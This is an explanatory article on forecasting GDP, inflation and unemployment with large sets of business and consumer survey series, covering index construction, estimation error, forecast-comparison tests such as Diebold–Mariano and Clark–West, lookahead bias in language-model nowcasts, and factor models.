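# Forecasting GDP, inflation and unemployment with large sets of survey indicators, and when the extra series help

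## What economic surveys ask, and why using hundreds of them is hard

Economic forecasters rely on short questionnaires in which firms and households tick boxes to report whether output, orders, prices, employment or their own finances have risen, fallen or stayed the same. The organisation running each survey turns the answers into time series. Central banks, research institutes, trade bodies and private companies run such surveys in most large economies, usually every month. Forecasters use the results to predict inflation, unemployment and growth in gross domestic product (GDP), partly because they come out well before many official statistics.

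Economic surveys produce a few headline indices that make the news and hundreds of detailed series, one for each combination of question, industry and country. The detailed series may hold information that is lost in the headline averages. But a forecaster has to estimate how much weight to give each series, often from only a hundred or so quarters of data, and each estimated weight adds error. Research on large survey datasets is mostly about whether the extra information improves forecasts more than the added error worsens them.

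Economists call survey series *soft data* and contrast them with *hard data*, meaning measured quantities and prices such as industrial production, payrolls, retail sales or interest rates. The names are slightly misleading, because statistical agencies also collect much of the hard data by questionnaire. *Soft Data vs. Hard Data*, an essay on American figures from the spring of 2025, distinguishes the two by quantitative precision. By that definition, an employer's answer about the size of its payroll is hard data if it gives a number, such as 212 people, and soft data if it says only "more than last month".

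### The main survey families

Financial markets watch purchasing managers' indices (PMIs) more closely than any other family of surveys. In the United States, the Institute for Supply Management (ISM), a professional body, asks supply executives each month how new orders, production, employment, prices and other aspects of their business compare with the month before. ISM's *Manufacturing PMI® at 48.2%* (2025) contains ten such indices and a headline figure, the plain average of five of them (new orders, production, employment, supplier deliveries and inventories). Readings above 50 indicate that manufacturing is expanding. Smith's *November ISM Report* (2026) gives a headline of 55.4 for November 2026, the eleventh month of expansion.

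S&P Global, a financial data company, runs PMIs in more than 40 economies, including a second one for the United States. Its headline manufacturing index uses unequal weights, from 0.3 on new orders down to 0.1 on inventories. The two American surveys have sometimes disagreed, as in 2016–18, when ISM's output index ran well ahead of official manufacturing production. S&P Global (2025) suggests that multinationals may have been answering ISM's questions for their worldwide business. S&P Global competes with ISM, so its account is not neutral, and ISM now says it asks only about US operations. Still, two series with nearly the same name can measure different things.

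The European Union has the largest harmonised survey programme, which began with a Commission decision in 1961. National institutes now use common questionnaires to survey consumers and firms in industry, services, retail trade and construction. According to the European Commission's *The Joint Harmonised EU Programme of Business and Consumer Surveys* (2023), the monthly samples cover about 134,000 firms and 32,000 consumers, though non-response usually reduces the business samples by about 30%. The Commission combines 15 of the series into an Economic Sentiment Indicator, designed to track GDP growth.

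The ifo Institute in Munich supplies German results to that programme and publishes the ifo Business Climate, the best-known leading indicator for Germany, which combines firms' views of their present situation with their expectations. The institute has also polled more than a thousand economists around the world about the countries they live in. *Forecasting GDP all over the World* (Garnitz, Lehmann and Wohlrabe, 2017) used that survey to forecast growth in 44 countries. Economists answering it are judging a whole economy, whereas a factory manager answering a PMI knows the order book first hand.

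Two consumer surveys dominate in the United States. George Katona founded the University of Michigan survey in 1946, according to the university's *Survey Description*. It now consists of about a thousand interviews a month, drawn from a random sample of postal addresses, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Conference Board, a business research group, publishes the Consumer Confidence Index and asks households, among other things, whether jobs are easy or hard to find. Researchers at the Chicago Fed have combined indices from both surveys with newer, higher-frequency measures to track consumer spending.

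Several regional Federal Reserve banks also survey manufacturers and service firms in their districts. The results are among the earliest American data for each month.

### What the questions are about

Some survey questions are about the respondent's own recent activity, such as whether shipments rose or fell. Others are about the respondent's expectations, such as for shipments over the next six months. A third kind is about the economy or "general business activity", which a manager may know little about beyond what newspapers report.

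Answers to these three sorts of question can differ widely. In April 2025, with American tariff policy changing from week to week, the regional Federal Reserve surveys recorded a collapse in general activity, and expected shipments looked even worse. Current shipments weakened much less, at worst to around their level in the shallow slump of 2023–24, and employment barely moved. *Soft Data vs. Hard Data* argues from this that most of the supposed conflict between soft and hard data was a conflict among survey questions. The argument is persuasive for those months, though it leaves open whether the gloomier answers contained early information about later months. A composite index that mixes all three sorts of question can therefore fall sharply while answers to every concrete question in it hold steady.

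Survey questions also differ in the comparison they ask for. A PMI question asks about change since last month. The European industry survey asks about production over the past three months, and the consumer survey asks about household finances over the past twelve. European manufacturers also report the level of their order books, as above or below normal for the season. Early in a recovery, order books can be growing fast but still be thin, so the change question gives a positive reading and the level question a negative one, and both can be right. A forecaster of growth who relies on the level question may do better to use its monthly change than the reading itself.

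The KOF institute in Switzerland asks firms whether their technical capacity and their workforce are too large, sufficient or too small. Kaufmann and Scheufele (2017), in *Business Tendency Surveys and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, expected such answers to relate more to the output gap (the percentage by which GDP is above or below its sustainable level) than to GDP growth. In their data, the survey helped explain the gap but added nothing to hard data in explaining growth.

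### From answers to numbers

Suppose 30% of firms report a rise, 50% no change and 20% a fall. The *diffusion index* is the percentage reporting a rise plus half the percentage reporting no change, here 30 + 25 = 55. The *balance* is the percentage reporting a rise minus the percentage reporting a fall, here +10. Since the three shares add up to 100, the diffusion index equals 50 plus half the balance, so the two contain the same information. PMI producers publish the diffusion index, while the Commission and ifo mainly use the balance.

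In ISM's November 2025 survey, 27.2% of respondents reported higher prices, 62.6% the same and 10.2% lower, which gives a balance of +17.0 and an index of 58.5. ISM seasonally adjusts the indexes for some other questions. The raw answers on new orders that month give an index of 46.2, while the seasonally adjusted index ISM published was 47.4.

Surveys with more answer options need a further rule. European consumers can choose "a lot better" or "a little better", and the Commission gives the milder answers, positive or negative, half weight. The University of Michigan adds 100 to the balance of each question, so the example above would score 110. According to its *Index Calculations*, the university then adds the scores of five questions, divides by 6.7558 (which ties the index to its 1966 base) and adds 2. Five scores of 110 would give an index of 83.4.

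All these measures count how many respondents report a change, without recording how large it is. A firm whose output fell by 1% counts the same as one whose output fell by 40%. In *Is the PMI a reliable indicator for nowcasting euro area real GDP?*, de Bondt and Saiz (2024) give this as a reason why the index can become less informative when output swings sharply, as it did in the pandemic.

One way to get from head counts to an average size of change is a method that Carlson and Parkin published in 1975. It starts from three assumptions:

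- A firm reports a rise only if its change exceeds some threshold α, and a fall only if its change is below −α.
- The threshold is the same for every firm, and the same for rises as for falls.
- Changes across firms follow a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

The share reporting a rise, P₊, is then the area under the normal curve above α, and the share reporting a fall, P₋, is the area below −α. Those are two equations in two unknowns. Writing Φ⁻¹ for the function that turns an area back into a number of standard deviations, the solution for the mean is

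μ = α × [Φ⁻¹(P₋) − Φ⁻¹(P₊)] / [Φ⁻¹(P₋) + Φ⁻¹(P₊)]

In the example, 20% of firms have price changes below −α, so −α is 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. Another 30% have price changes above α, so α is 0.52 standard deviations above the mean. The distance from −α to α, which is 2α, is therefore about 1.37σ, so σ is about 1.46α and the mean is about 0.23α. If firms report a price change only once it reaches 1%, then α is 1% and the average price change was about 0.23%.

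The method uses the size of the "no change" group, which the balance ignores. The difference can be large:

| Rise / same / fall (%) | Diffusion index | Balance | Carlson–Parkin mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 / 50 / 20 | 55 | +10 | 0.23α |
| 15 / 80 / 5 | 55 | +10 | 0.23α |
| 50 / 10 / 40 | 55 | +10 | 1.00α |

In the last row hardly any firm reports no change, so the formula implies that changes are very widely spread, and the same balance corresponds to a much larger average. This assumes that the threshold is fixed. If firms became quicker to tick "higher" or "lower", the formula would show a change in the economy when only answering habits had changed. The threshold cannot be estimated from the answers, so a forecaster has to take it from outside data or, like Kaufmann and Scheufele, set it to one and standardise the series afterwards. They also had to adjust the shares, because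 the formula fails when no firm chooses one of the answers. They still preferred the method to the balance on Swiss data.

Whichever measure a forecaster picks, its neutral point may not match zero growth in the official statistics. ISM uses past data to estimate the threshold above which PMI readings have gone with a growing US economy. In November 2025 it put that threshold at 42.3 and counted 67 straight months of expansion. By August 2026 ISM (2026) was using 47.5 and counted 22 months. With the old threshold, the count would have been 76.

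### Targets, nowcasts and the core model

Researchers in this field often forecast three variables. GDP growth is the change in the volume of everything an economy produces, and most countries publish it quarterly. Inflation is the rate of change of consumer prices, and the unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that is without a job and looking for one. Both are usually published monthly. Some researchers forecast employment growth instead of unemployment, because surveys of firms ask about staff numbers and not about people looking for work.

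A *forecast* concerns a period that has not begun, while a *nowcast* estimates the current or just-ended period before the official figure appears. The simplest survey nowcast is a rule of thumb that de Bondt and Saiz describe for the euro area. It estimates quarterly GDP growth, in percent, by subtracting 50 from the quarter's average composite PMI for output and dividing the result by ten. An average of 53 therefore gives an estimate of 0.3%.

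To judge whether extra series help, a researcher needs something for them to beat. That is the *core model*, a small benchmark that usually contains past values of the target and perhaps a few standard indicators. Its barest form is the first-order autoregression that Garnitz and colleagues used as their benchmark,

yₜ = c + φyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where y is the target, c and φ are estimated numbers and ε is whatever the model failed to predict. Many economies grow at a fairly steady pace outside recessions, so this is harder to beat than it looks. It matters, too, whether the core model already includes a headline survey index. Beating an autoregression with 200 survey series shows that surveys contain information about the target. It takes a core model with the headline PMI in it to show that the other 199 do.

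### How one questionnaire becomes hundreds of series

The European industry survey has seven core monthly questions. The European Commission's *General information* lists 24 branches of manufacturing, from food products to the repair of machinery, by which the answers can be broken down. Seven questions for each of 24 branches make 168 series for one country, or 4,536 if all 27 member states had complete data. The actual number is lower because confidentiality rules prevent the publication of data for some small branches, and some countries have interrupted their surveys. The surveys of services, retail trade, construction and consumers add more series, as do the quarterly questions.

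Other surveys yield many series in the same way. The University of Michigan splits its results by income and by the value of households' stock holdings. Its headline index uses only five questions, and Barnes and Olivei found in *The Michigan Surveys of Consumers and Consumer Spending* that a broader set contains information about consumption that the index lacks. Kaufmann and Scheufele assembled 150 Swiss survey series but only 52 series of hard data. For France, over a thousand detailed survey series are available, according to *Improved GDP nowcasting using large datasets* from the French Treasury (DG Trésor).

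Finer breakdowns leave fewer respondents behind each number. Estonia's industry sample has about 160 firms before non-response. If they were spread evenly over 24 branches, each branch would have fewer than seven, and one firm changing its answer from "same" to "lower" would move its branch's balance by about 15 points. If respondents were a simple random sample and 30% answered "higher", 50% "same" and 20% "lower", the balance would have a standard error of 7 points with 100 firms and about 31 points with five. Most institutes survey the same firms every month, which makes the series steadier, but branch-level balances in small countries are still noisy.

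The number of predictors also grows because GDP is quarterly and most survey series are monthly. A forecaster who treats each month's value separately has three predictors for every series.

### What each extra coefficient costs

The French Treasury study describes conventional methods as ill-suited to datasets of this size, and most GDP nowcasts still come from linear regressions on a handful of variables. The difficulty lies in estimating the coefficients. Suppose a forecaster regresses GDP growth on k series over T past quarters by ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. Even if the model is right, the fitted coefficients will differ from the true ones, because they partly fit the random shocks in those T quarters. The forecast error then combines an unpredictable shock, with variance σ², and the error from using the wrong coefficients.

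There is an exact result for a simple case. If the predictors are normally distributed with mean zero, and independent from one quarter to the next, the second part has an average variance of

σ² × k / (T − k − 1)

To derive this, let X be the table of past predictor values and ε the past shocks. The least squares estimates differ from the true coefficients by (X′X)⁻¹X′ε, so the added variance for a new set of predictor values x is σ²x′(X′X)⁻¹x. With normal predictors whose covariance matrix is Σ, the average of (X′X)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(T − k − 1), and the average of x′Σ⁻¹x is k.

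With 100 quarters of data, which is 25 years, the cost runs as follows:

| Predictors (k) | Added error variance | Increase in typical error (root mean square) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 5% | 3% |
| 20 | 25% | 12% |
| 50 | 102% | 42% |
| 80 | 421% | 128% |

Five predictors add little to the error variance, but fifty double it, so half of it then comes from estimating the coefficients. Once the number of predictors, k, exceeds the number of observations, T, least squares has no unique solution, because infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past perfectly.

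The result does not depend on Σ, so twenty-four manufacturing branches that rise and fall together add as much estimation error as twenty-four unrelated series, although they contain far less information. This is a problem for survey data, where series from the same sector tend to move closely together.

By the same formula, adding q series to a core model with k₀ predictors lowers the expected squared error only if the new series, with their true coefficients, would remove more than q/(T − k₀ − 1) of the variance that the core model leaves unexplained. With T = 100 and five core predictors, one extra series has to remove a little over 1%, and many survey questions might do that. Forty-five extra series have to remove 48% in total. Real data are not independent from quarter to quarter, so these numbers indicate only rough magnitudes.

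Actual samples are often shorter than 100 quarters. The Swiss study covered January 1995 to June 2015, or 82 quarters, so least squares on all 150 survey series was impossible, and using only the 52 hard series would have added about 180% to the error variance. S&P Global's survey of American services began in 2009, so it will cover about 70 quarters by late 2026. With a sample that size, 50 predictors would add about 260% to the error variance. Monthly targets such as inflation have three times as many observations, but neighbouring months resemble each other, so they provide less than three times as much information.

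The penalty in the formula rises with the number of coefficients estimated, and a forecaster can use many series while estimating few coefficients. Composite indices work this way. For the Economic Sentiment Indicator, the European Commission puts each of the 15 balances on a common scale and then applies fixed sector weights: 40% for industry, 30% for services, 20% for consumers and 5% each for construction and retail trade. A forecaster who uses the indicator estimates one coefficient instead of 15. Other methods rely more on the data to set the weights, either by extracting a few common movements (factors) from the whole set or by pulling all the coefficients towards zero (shrinkage).

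Fixed weights also have a drawback, because they are chosen with a particular target in mind, which for the Commission was GDP growth. None of the 15 balances comes from a question about prices, although manufacturers, builders, retailers and service firms all report every month whether they expect to raise their prices. An inflation forecaster who uses only the headline indicator misses those answers.

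## Setting up a fair test of the extra series

A forecaster can calculate roughly how much error extra coefficients add to a forecast, but needs past data to measure how much information the extra series contain. The usual method is an *out-of-sample test*, in which the researcher goes back to a succession of past dates, works out what each model would have predicted from the data then available, and compares the errors. A model's fit to the data used to estimate it is a poor guide to how well it will forecast. Over 100 quarters, a least squares regression on fifty series of random numbers would on average explain about half of the variance of GDP growth, but it would be useless for forecasting growth in the next quarter.

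Lehmann and Reif (2021), in *Predicting the German Economy*, ran such a test on the headline indices of ifo, the European Commission, the producer of the PMI, and ZEW. ZEW, a research institute in Mannheim, polls about 350 financial experts instead of firms. The paper's simple models make the procedure easy to follow.

### Fixing the target and the horizon

Statistical offices revise their first estimates of quarterly GDP growth, sometimes for years, so a forecast can be scored against several published values. Lehmann and Reif used the first release, which gets the most media attention. An official setting interest rates may care more about the revised figure, which should be closer to what happened. The choice affects how accurate the forecasts look. The RMSE (root mean squared error) of the GDP nowcasts was between 38% and 54% of the standard deviation of GDP growth against the first release,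 and between 48% and 62% against the latest figures.

The forecast horizon also affects which series does best. In the simplest of Lehmann and Reif's models, ifo's expectations index gave the best nowcasts, with an RMSE of 0.34 percentage points. For the following quarter, ifo's index of the present situation did better, with an RMSE of 0.39 against 0.45 for the expectations index. This is odd because the expectations question is about the next six months, and Lehmann and Reif offer several explanations without settling on one. A researcher who chose the horizon after seeing these results could make either index look better.

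### A core model worth beating

Suppose a model with past growth and 200 detailed survey series has an RMSE of 0.48 percentage points. Whether that is good depends on the core model. With invented but plausible numbers:

| Core model | Its RMSE | Relative RMSE of the survey model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Past growth only | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Past growth and the headline PMI | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Past growth, headline PMI, production and payrolls | 0.47 | 1.02 |

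Most of the 20% gain in the top row comes from information already in the headline PMI, and the survey detail adds only 4%. A forecaster who also uses production and payrolls would get worse forecasts by switching to the survey model. For that forecaster, the useful comparison is the strong core model with and without the survey series, because only the extra series differ.

A core model can be weak even if it contains sensible indicators. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, tested whether language models' readings of Federal Reserve documents improve nowcasts of American growth and inflation. Their core model used eleven monthly series of hard data, but its GDP nowcasts were no more accurate than a running mean of past growth. An improvement on that model would be of little use to a forecaster unless it also beat the running mean.

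### Replaying the past

Lehmann and Reif's data began in the first quarter of 2005. They used the first 28 quarters to estimate the coefficients initially and produced their first nowcast for the first quarter of 2012. Then they moved forward one quarter, took the GDP figures as the Bundesbank's real-time database recorded them at that date, re-estimated every model and forecast again. They repeated this until the third quarter of 2019, for a total of 31 nowcasts.

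Their estimation sample grew at each step. Other researchers use a *rolling window*, which drops the oldest quarter whenever a new one is added. A rolling window adapts faster if relationships change, but it leaves fewer observations for each coefficient.

At each date the researcher also has to repeat every choice that depends on data, such as which series to include, how many lags to use and how strongly to shrink the coefficients. If the latest months of a series were unpublished at that date, the test must leave them out too. Results often look worse this way because the researcher can't use hindsight. In one version of their models, Lehmann and Reif let a standard statistical criterion choose the number of lags. For output in services, the RMSE of the PMI nowcasts was 0.42 with the chosen lags and 0.32 without any lags. A researcher who picked the better version after seeing these results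 would have overstated the accuracy a forecaster could have expected at the time.

Both models must also be tested on the same quarters, and a mismatch is easy to miss. Lehmann and Reif call an indicator practically relevant if its RMSE is below the standard deviation of the target, and all of theirs are well below it. But their standard deviation for GDP growth, 0.91 points, covers 2005 to 2019. Over a third of the variance in that period comes from the first quarter of 2009, when German GDP fell by more than 4%. The forecast errors start only in 2012, when growth was much steadier, so the test was too easy. The ranking of the indicators is not affected.

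### Relative RMSE, and how one quarter can produce the whole gain

If the core model has an RMSE of 0.50 and the augmented model 0.46, the relative RMSE is 0.46/0.50 = 0.92, an 8% reduction. The mean squared error falls by about 15%, from 0.25 to 0.2116. An "8% improvement" in one paper and a "15% improvement" in another may therefore be the same size, if the first reports RMSE and the second mean squared error.

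Squaring gives large errors a great deal of weight. Suppose the figures above come from 40 quarters, one of them a crisis in which the core model's forecast is wrong by 2.00 points and the augmented model's by 1.57. The squared errors add up like this:

| | Core model | Augmented model | Relative RMSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis quarter | 4.00 | 2.46 | 0.79 |
| Other 39 quarters | 6.00 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
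| All 40 quarters | 10.00 | 8.46 | 0.92 |

Outside the crisis, the extra series did not improve the forecasts. If the augmented model's error in the crisis had been 1.40 instead, with the same totals, the model would have been 4% worse in the other 39 quarters.

The simplest check is to recompute the ratio without the most extreme quarter, and then separately for the years before and after it. Plotting the running total of the differences in squared errors also helps, because a lasting advantage appears as a steady climb and a single lucky quarter as one step. Such checks often change the conclusion. *Should We Trust in Leading Indicators?*, a German study of the 2008–09 crisis, found that only a few single-indicator models had performed well before the crisis, though averaging the forecasts of many could make them much more reliable. In the American study by Arunkumar and colleagues, the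 training data of some language models could have included the outcomes. Those models improved or worsened the GDP nowcasts depending on whether the researchers left out 2020 or 2021.

A gain made in a crisis can still be real, and users would value it more than any other. But it is one observation.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Even a gain spread over many quarters may be luck. The standard test, which Diebold and Mariano published in 1995, uses the difference between the two squared errors in each period,

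dₜ = e²₁ₜ − e²₂ₜ

where e₁ is the core model's error and e₂ the augmented model's. If the models are equally accurate, d should average about zero. With P forecasts, the test statistic is

DM = √P × d̄ / σ̂

where d̄ is the average of d and σ̂² is an estimate of its long-run variance, meaning the ordinary variance plus an allowance for correlation between neighbouring periods. If the two models are equally accurate, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution. A value above 1.645 is then evidence, at the 5% level, that the augmented model is better.

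The allowance for correlation is needed when forecasts are made several periods ahead, because successive forecasts then miss the same shocks. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, showed that in short samples the estimated variance is then frequently negative, so the statistic cannot be computed. Some estimators are constructed so that the variance is never negative.

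An extreme quarter can also keep the test from finding a gain significant, however large the gain is. Suppose the two models' squared errors are identical in all of the 40 quarters above except the crisis, where the difference is D. The average of d is D/40 and its standard deviation is D√39/40, so the statistic is √(40/39), or about 1.01, whether D is 1.5 or 1,500. It stays the same because a larger D raises the average and the standard deviation in proportion.

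Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, proved a general version of this result. As the shock in a single period grows very large relative to the sample, the absolute value of the statistic tends to one, even if one model is slightly better in all the other periods. A pandemic quarter can therefore hide a real difference in accuracy in normal times. They compared nowcasts of American nominal GDP from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a panel of economists, with a benchmark of no growth. The economists were significantly more accurate when the Covid quarters were excluded, but the test detected no difference when they were included.

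They recommend leaving short, extreme episodes out of the pooled test. This is sensible, but it discards the quarters in which forecasts matter most. For an episode whose date is known, they therefore propose a separate test of whether the difference in squared errors is further from its average than in, say, 95% of ordinary quarters.

When relative accuracy drifts slowly, researchers can use Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test, which computes a similar statistic over a moving window and compares the largest value with a higher threshold. The test does not suit very short episodes because its error rates become unreliable when the window is a tenth of the sample, which would be four quarters here.

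Macroeconomic samples are also too short to detect small gains. Arunkumar and colleagues scored their nowcasts over 50 quarters between 2012 and 2024, excluding the second and third quarters of 2020. They calculated that a GDP gain would have to be at least about 9% to 13% of RMSE for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The figure depends on the models, but by that standard the test would probably miss the 8% gain in the example even if the gain were real. Finding no significant difference in such a sample is therefore weak evidence that the extra series are useless.

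### Why nested models need the Clark–West adjustment

The core model is usually *nested* in the augmented one, meaning that the augmented model becomes the core model when the coefficients on the extra series are zero. If their true values are zero, estimating them only adds error to the forecasts. By the formula in the previous section, a core model with 5 predictors and 100 quarters of data has an expected squared error of 1.05σ². Adding 20 irrelevant series raises it to 1.34σ², so the expected relative RMSE is about 1.13. A relative RMSE of 1.00 would therefore be a sign that the extra series contain some information, but a Diebold–Mariano test would treat it as no difference.

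Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, proposed a correction. Write ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ for the two forecasts. Since e₂ = e₁ + (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂), a little algebra gives

e₁² − e₂² = 2e₁(ŷ₂ − ŷ₁) − (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)²

If the extra series are irrelevant, the core model's error is unpredictable and the first term on the right averages about zero. The other term can only be negative, and it pushes the comparison in favour of the core model. Clark and West add it back:

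fₜ = e²₁ₜ − [e²₂ₜ − (ŷ₁ₜ − ŷ₂ₜ)²]

The researcher regresses f on a constant and looks at the t-statistic. If it exceeds 1.282, the researcher can reject at the 10% level the hypothesis that the extra series are irrelevant. The threshold for the 5% level is 1.645. The test is one-sided because the only alternative of interest is that the series help.

Equivalently, f = 2e₁(ŷ₂ − ŷ₁), which is positive whenever adding the extra series moves the forecast towards the outcome, even if it overshoots. Suppose the core model predicts growth of 0.30%, the augmented model predicts 0.70%, and the outcome is 0.45%. The core model was closer, and the plain difference in squared errors is 0.0225 − 0.0625 = −0.04. Adding back the squared gap between the forecasts, 0.16, gives f = +0.12, so this quarter counts in favour of the extra series in the Clark–West test.

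In 48 sets of simulations where the extra predictors were irrelevant, the adjusted test at the 10% level typically rejected about 8% of the time, close to the intended 10%. The unadjusted test typically rejected less than 1% of the time, so it would also miss many series that do help.

Clark and West base their critical values on theory for models estimated by least squares and on tables that go up to 20 extra predictors, so the values are at best a rough guide for a model that condenses 200 survey series into factors or shrinks their coefficients. The adjustment also does not suit two models that share some predictors when neither contains the other, such as a PMI model and an ifo model that both use past growth. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) presents a test for such pairs that adds a small random disturbance to both parts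 of the Diebold–Mariano ratio.

### Information and accuracy are different questions

A significant Clark–West result means that the extra series would help a forecaster who knew the right coefficients, but the model with estimated coefficients may still forecast worse than the core model. For example, 20 extra series added to the same core model (5 predictors, 100 quarters) might remove 15% of the remaining variance if their true coefficients were known. That is a large reduction, but they would need to remove 21% to offset the error from estimating their coefficients. The augmented model's RMSE would therefore be about 4% higher than the core model's. With enough forecasts, the Clark–West test would be significant even though the relative RMSE was above 1.

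A forecaster deciding which model to use next quarter needs to compare the models' forecasts as they are, including estimation error. A Diebold–Mariano test can do this if the researcher estimates both models on a rolling window of fixed length. Estimation error then persists however long the test period is, and the normal distribution remains a reasonable approximation for the test statistic. Giacomini and White set out this approach in 2006, and Iacone and colleagues follow it.

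If the Clark–West test is significant but the relative RMSE is above 1, the natural next step is to keep the series and estimate fewer coefficients, or estimate them more cautiously. If a paper reports only the Clark–West test, readers can't tell whether the model is worth using.

### Do revised data change the ranking?

Many studies use the latest revised data for the whole sample period because real-time vintages are hard to assemble. This could bias a comparison between surveys and hard data. Statistical offices revise industrial production and orders after publication, while survey results seldom change much. A test on revised data therefore uses more accurate hard indicators than forecasters had at the time.

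German evidence suggests that using revised data biases the ranking of indicators only modestly. When Lehmann and Reif repeated their exercise on the latest vintage, the indicators ranked in nearly the same order, though almost all the forecast errors were larger. But all their predictors were survey indices, so mainly the GDP series changed. Their result cannot show whether revised data make production figures look more useful for forecasting than they were in real time.

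Heinisch and Scheufele (2017), in *Should Forecasters Use Real-time Data to Evaluate Leading Indicator Models*, addressed that question directly by comparing surveys with industrial production and orders. They too found that real-time data had little effect on the relative performance of the indicators, except that final data could understate the role of surveys in the best combination of the two kinds of data. This exception matters more than the general finding for a forecaster deciding whether to add survey series to a core model of hard data, because a test on revised data is likely to understate their value somewhat.

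### Hindsight and the search for a winner

A researcher can use real-time vintages and still use future information when choosing the series. Suppose 1,000 survey series are pure noise. Over 100 quarters, about 12 of them would have a correlation with GDP growth stronger than 0.25 in either direction by chance. If the researcher picks those 12 using the whole sample and then runs an "out-of-sample" test on its second half, they will look useful because they were chosen partly for their fit to the outcomes in that half.

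The choice of transformation can have the same effect. The German indices can be used as levels or as monthly or quarterly changes. Lehmann and Reif found that for total GDP, changes generally gave better nowcasts, while levels gave better forecasts of the next quarter. They had chosen changes as their baseline based on earlier research, and reported the comparison separately. Choosing the better transformation for each horizon after seeing the results would have lowered the reported errors.

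Trying many models has a similar effect even if each test is clean. With 20 worthless and independent models, the chance that at least one passes a test at the 5% level is 64%. Readers can't allow for this if a paper reports only the winner. Researchers can correct for it by setting a stricter threshold the more models they try. When Arunkumar and colleagues did so, none of the gains from using Federal Reserve text remained significant.

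Lehmann and Reif used a *model confidence set*, which discards models until none of those left is significantly less accurate than the best one. In their nowcasts of total GDP with lags, five of the six indices remained in the set, with RMSEs from 0.36 to 0.40, so the evidence did not support choosing the index with the lowest RMSE over the other four.

### Why language models need live scoring

Using real-time vintages is not enough to make a test of a language model fair, because the model may have learned the outcomes in training. If its training text runs to 2024, it includes reports of inflation in 2022, and restricting the model's input to data from 2021 does not remove what it learned from them. Arunkumar and colleagues named a past quarter, gave models no other information, and asked whether American growth had been above or below 2%. Six of the seven modern models did better than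 a set of models trained only on text from before the year in question. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) devised tests for this kind of bias in macroeconomic forecasting, and none of the modern language models they examined passed.

Testing a language model only on periods after its training ended removes lookahead bias, but *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) notes that this leaves a short test window. The cleanest version is to record forecasts before the official figures exist. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* with a benchmark called LiveMacroEval. Four language models with web search produced hourly nowcasts of sixteen American indicators, including GDP, consumer prices, unemployment and the two ISM headline indices. The nowcasts for each figure stopped at its official release.

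The study weights each indicator by how strongly surprises in it have moved share prices, so its main score is not an RMSE. On that score, OpenAI's GPT-5 tied with the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of professional economists. The other three models did worse than the consensus, but two of them beat an automatic time-series model that used only each indicator's own past. If the time-series model had been the only benchmark, three of the four models would have looked successful. The targets ran from November 2025 to March 2026, which gives about five readings of each monthly indicator, and the sample can grow only as statistical offices publish new data.

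## Summarising many survey series in a few factors

A forecaster with 200 survey series and 100 quarters of data can't estimate 200 coefficients, but may not need to. When demand picks up, orders, output and hiring plans tend to improve in most industries at once, so a few common movements may contain most of the useful information in the 200 series. A factor model estimates those movements from the data, and the forecaster then needs coefficients only for them. The Economic Sentiment Indicator also combines survey series, but with weights that the European Commission fixed in advance.

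### The factor model

The model splits each series into a part that it shares with the others and a part of its own:

Xᵢₜ = λᵢFₜ + eᵢₜ

Here Xᵢₜ is the value of series i in month t, and Fₜ is the unobserved factor. The loading λᵢ measures how strongly series i moves with the factor. Economists call the remainder, eᵢₜ, noise, though it includes real events, such as a strike in one industry, as well as sampling error. With several factors, series i has a loading on each, and λᵢFₜ is the sum of each factor multiplied by its loading.

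The standard way to forecast with this model comes from Stock and Watson (2002), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, where "diffusion indexes" means estimated factors and not the survey measure of that name. The forecaster first estimates the factors by *principal components*, which means choosing the loadings and factor values that minimise the sum of squared noise terms,

Σᵢ Σₜ (Xᵢₜ − λᵢFₜ)²

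The first factor is the weighted sum of the series that has the largest variance when the squared weights must add up to one. Each further factor is the weighted sum with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the earlier factors. This step does not use the variable being forecast.

The forecaster then regresses the target on the estimated factors and its own past:

yₜ₊ₕ = α + βFₜ + γyₜ + εₜ₊ₕ

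where h is the forecast horizon. Further lags can enter as well. Stock and Watson estimated a separate regression for each horizon, because projecting the factors themselves forward month by month would take many more parameters.

With two factors and one past value, the regression has three slopes whether the panel has 20 series or 200. Over 100 quarters, three predictors add only about 3% to the forecast error variance. The forecaster must also estimate 200 loadings, but can use 20,000 survey observations to do so, compared with 100 observations of the target. Stock and Watson proved in a companion paper, *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*, that as the numbers of series and periods grow, these forecasts approach those of a forecaster who knew the true factors. The proof assumes that the noise in different series is only weakly correlated, which is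 doubtful for surveys.

### Preparing the panel and choosing the number of factors

Principal components give more weight to series with a larger variance, so the results depend on the units of each series. A balance that swings by 30 points has 100 times the variance of one that swings by 3. Researchers therefore standardise each series, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In survey panels, however, this gives a branch with seven respondents the same variance as a national total with thousands, although much of the branch's variance may be sampling error.

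The series should also have no trend. Stock and Watson used growth rates for industrial production and most other hard data, but left the purchasing managers' indices as they were, since these already measure change. They treated any value more than ten interquartile ranges from the median as missing. Kaufmann and Scheufele set the limit at six for their Swiss survey panel.

To choose the number of factors, forecasters often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

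log σ̂² + k × log T / T

where σ̂² is the average squared residual of the forecasting regression and k its number of coefficients. The model with the lowest value wins. With 100 observations, an extra factor has to reduce σ̂² by about 4.5% to earn its place, and with 300 observations by about 1.9%.

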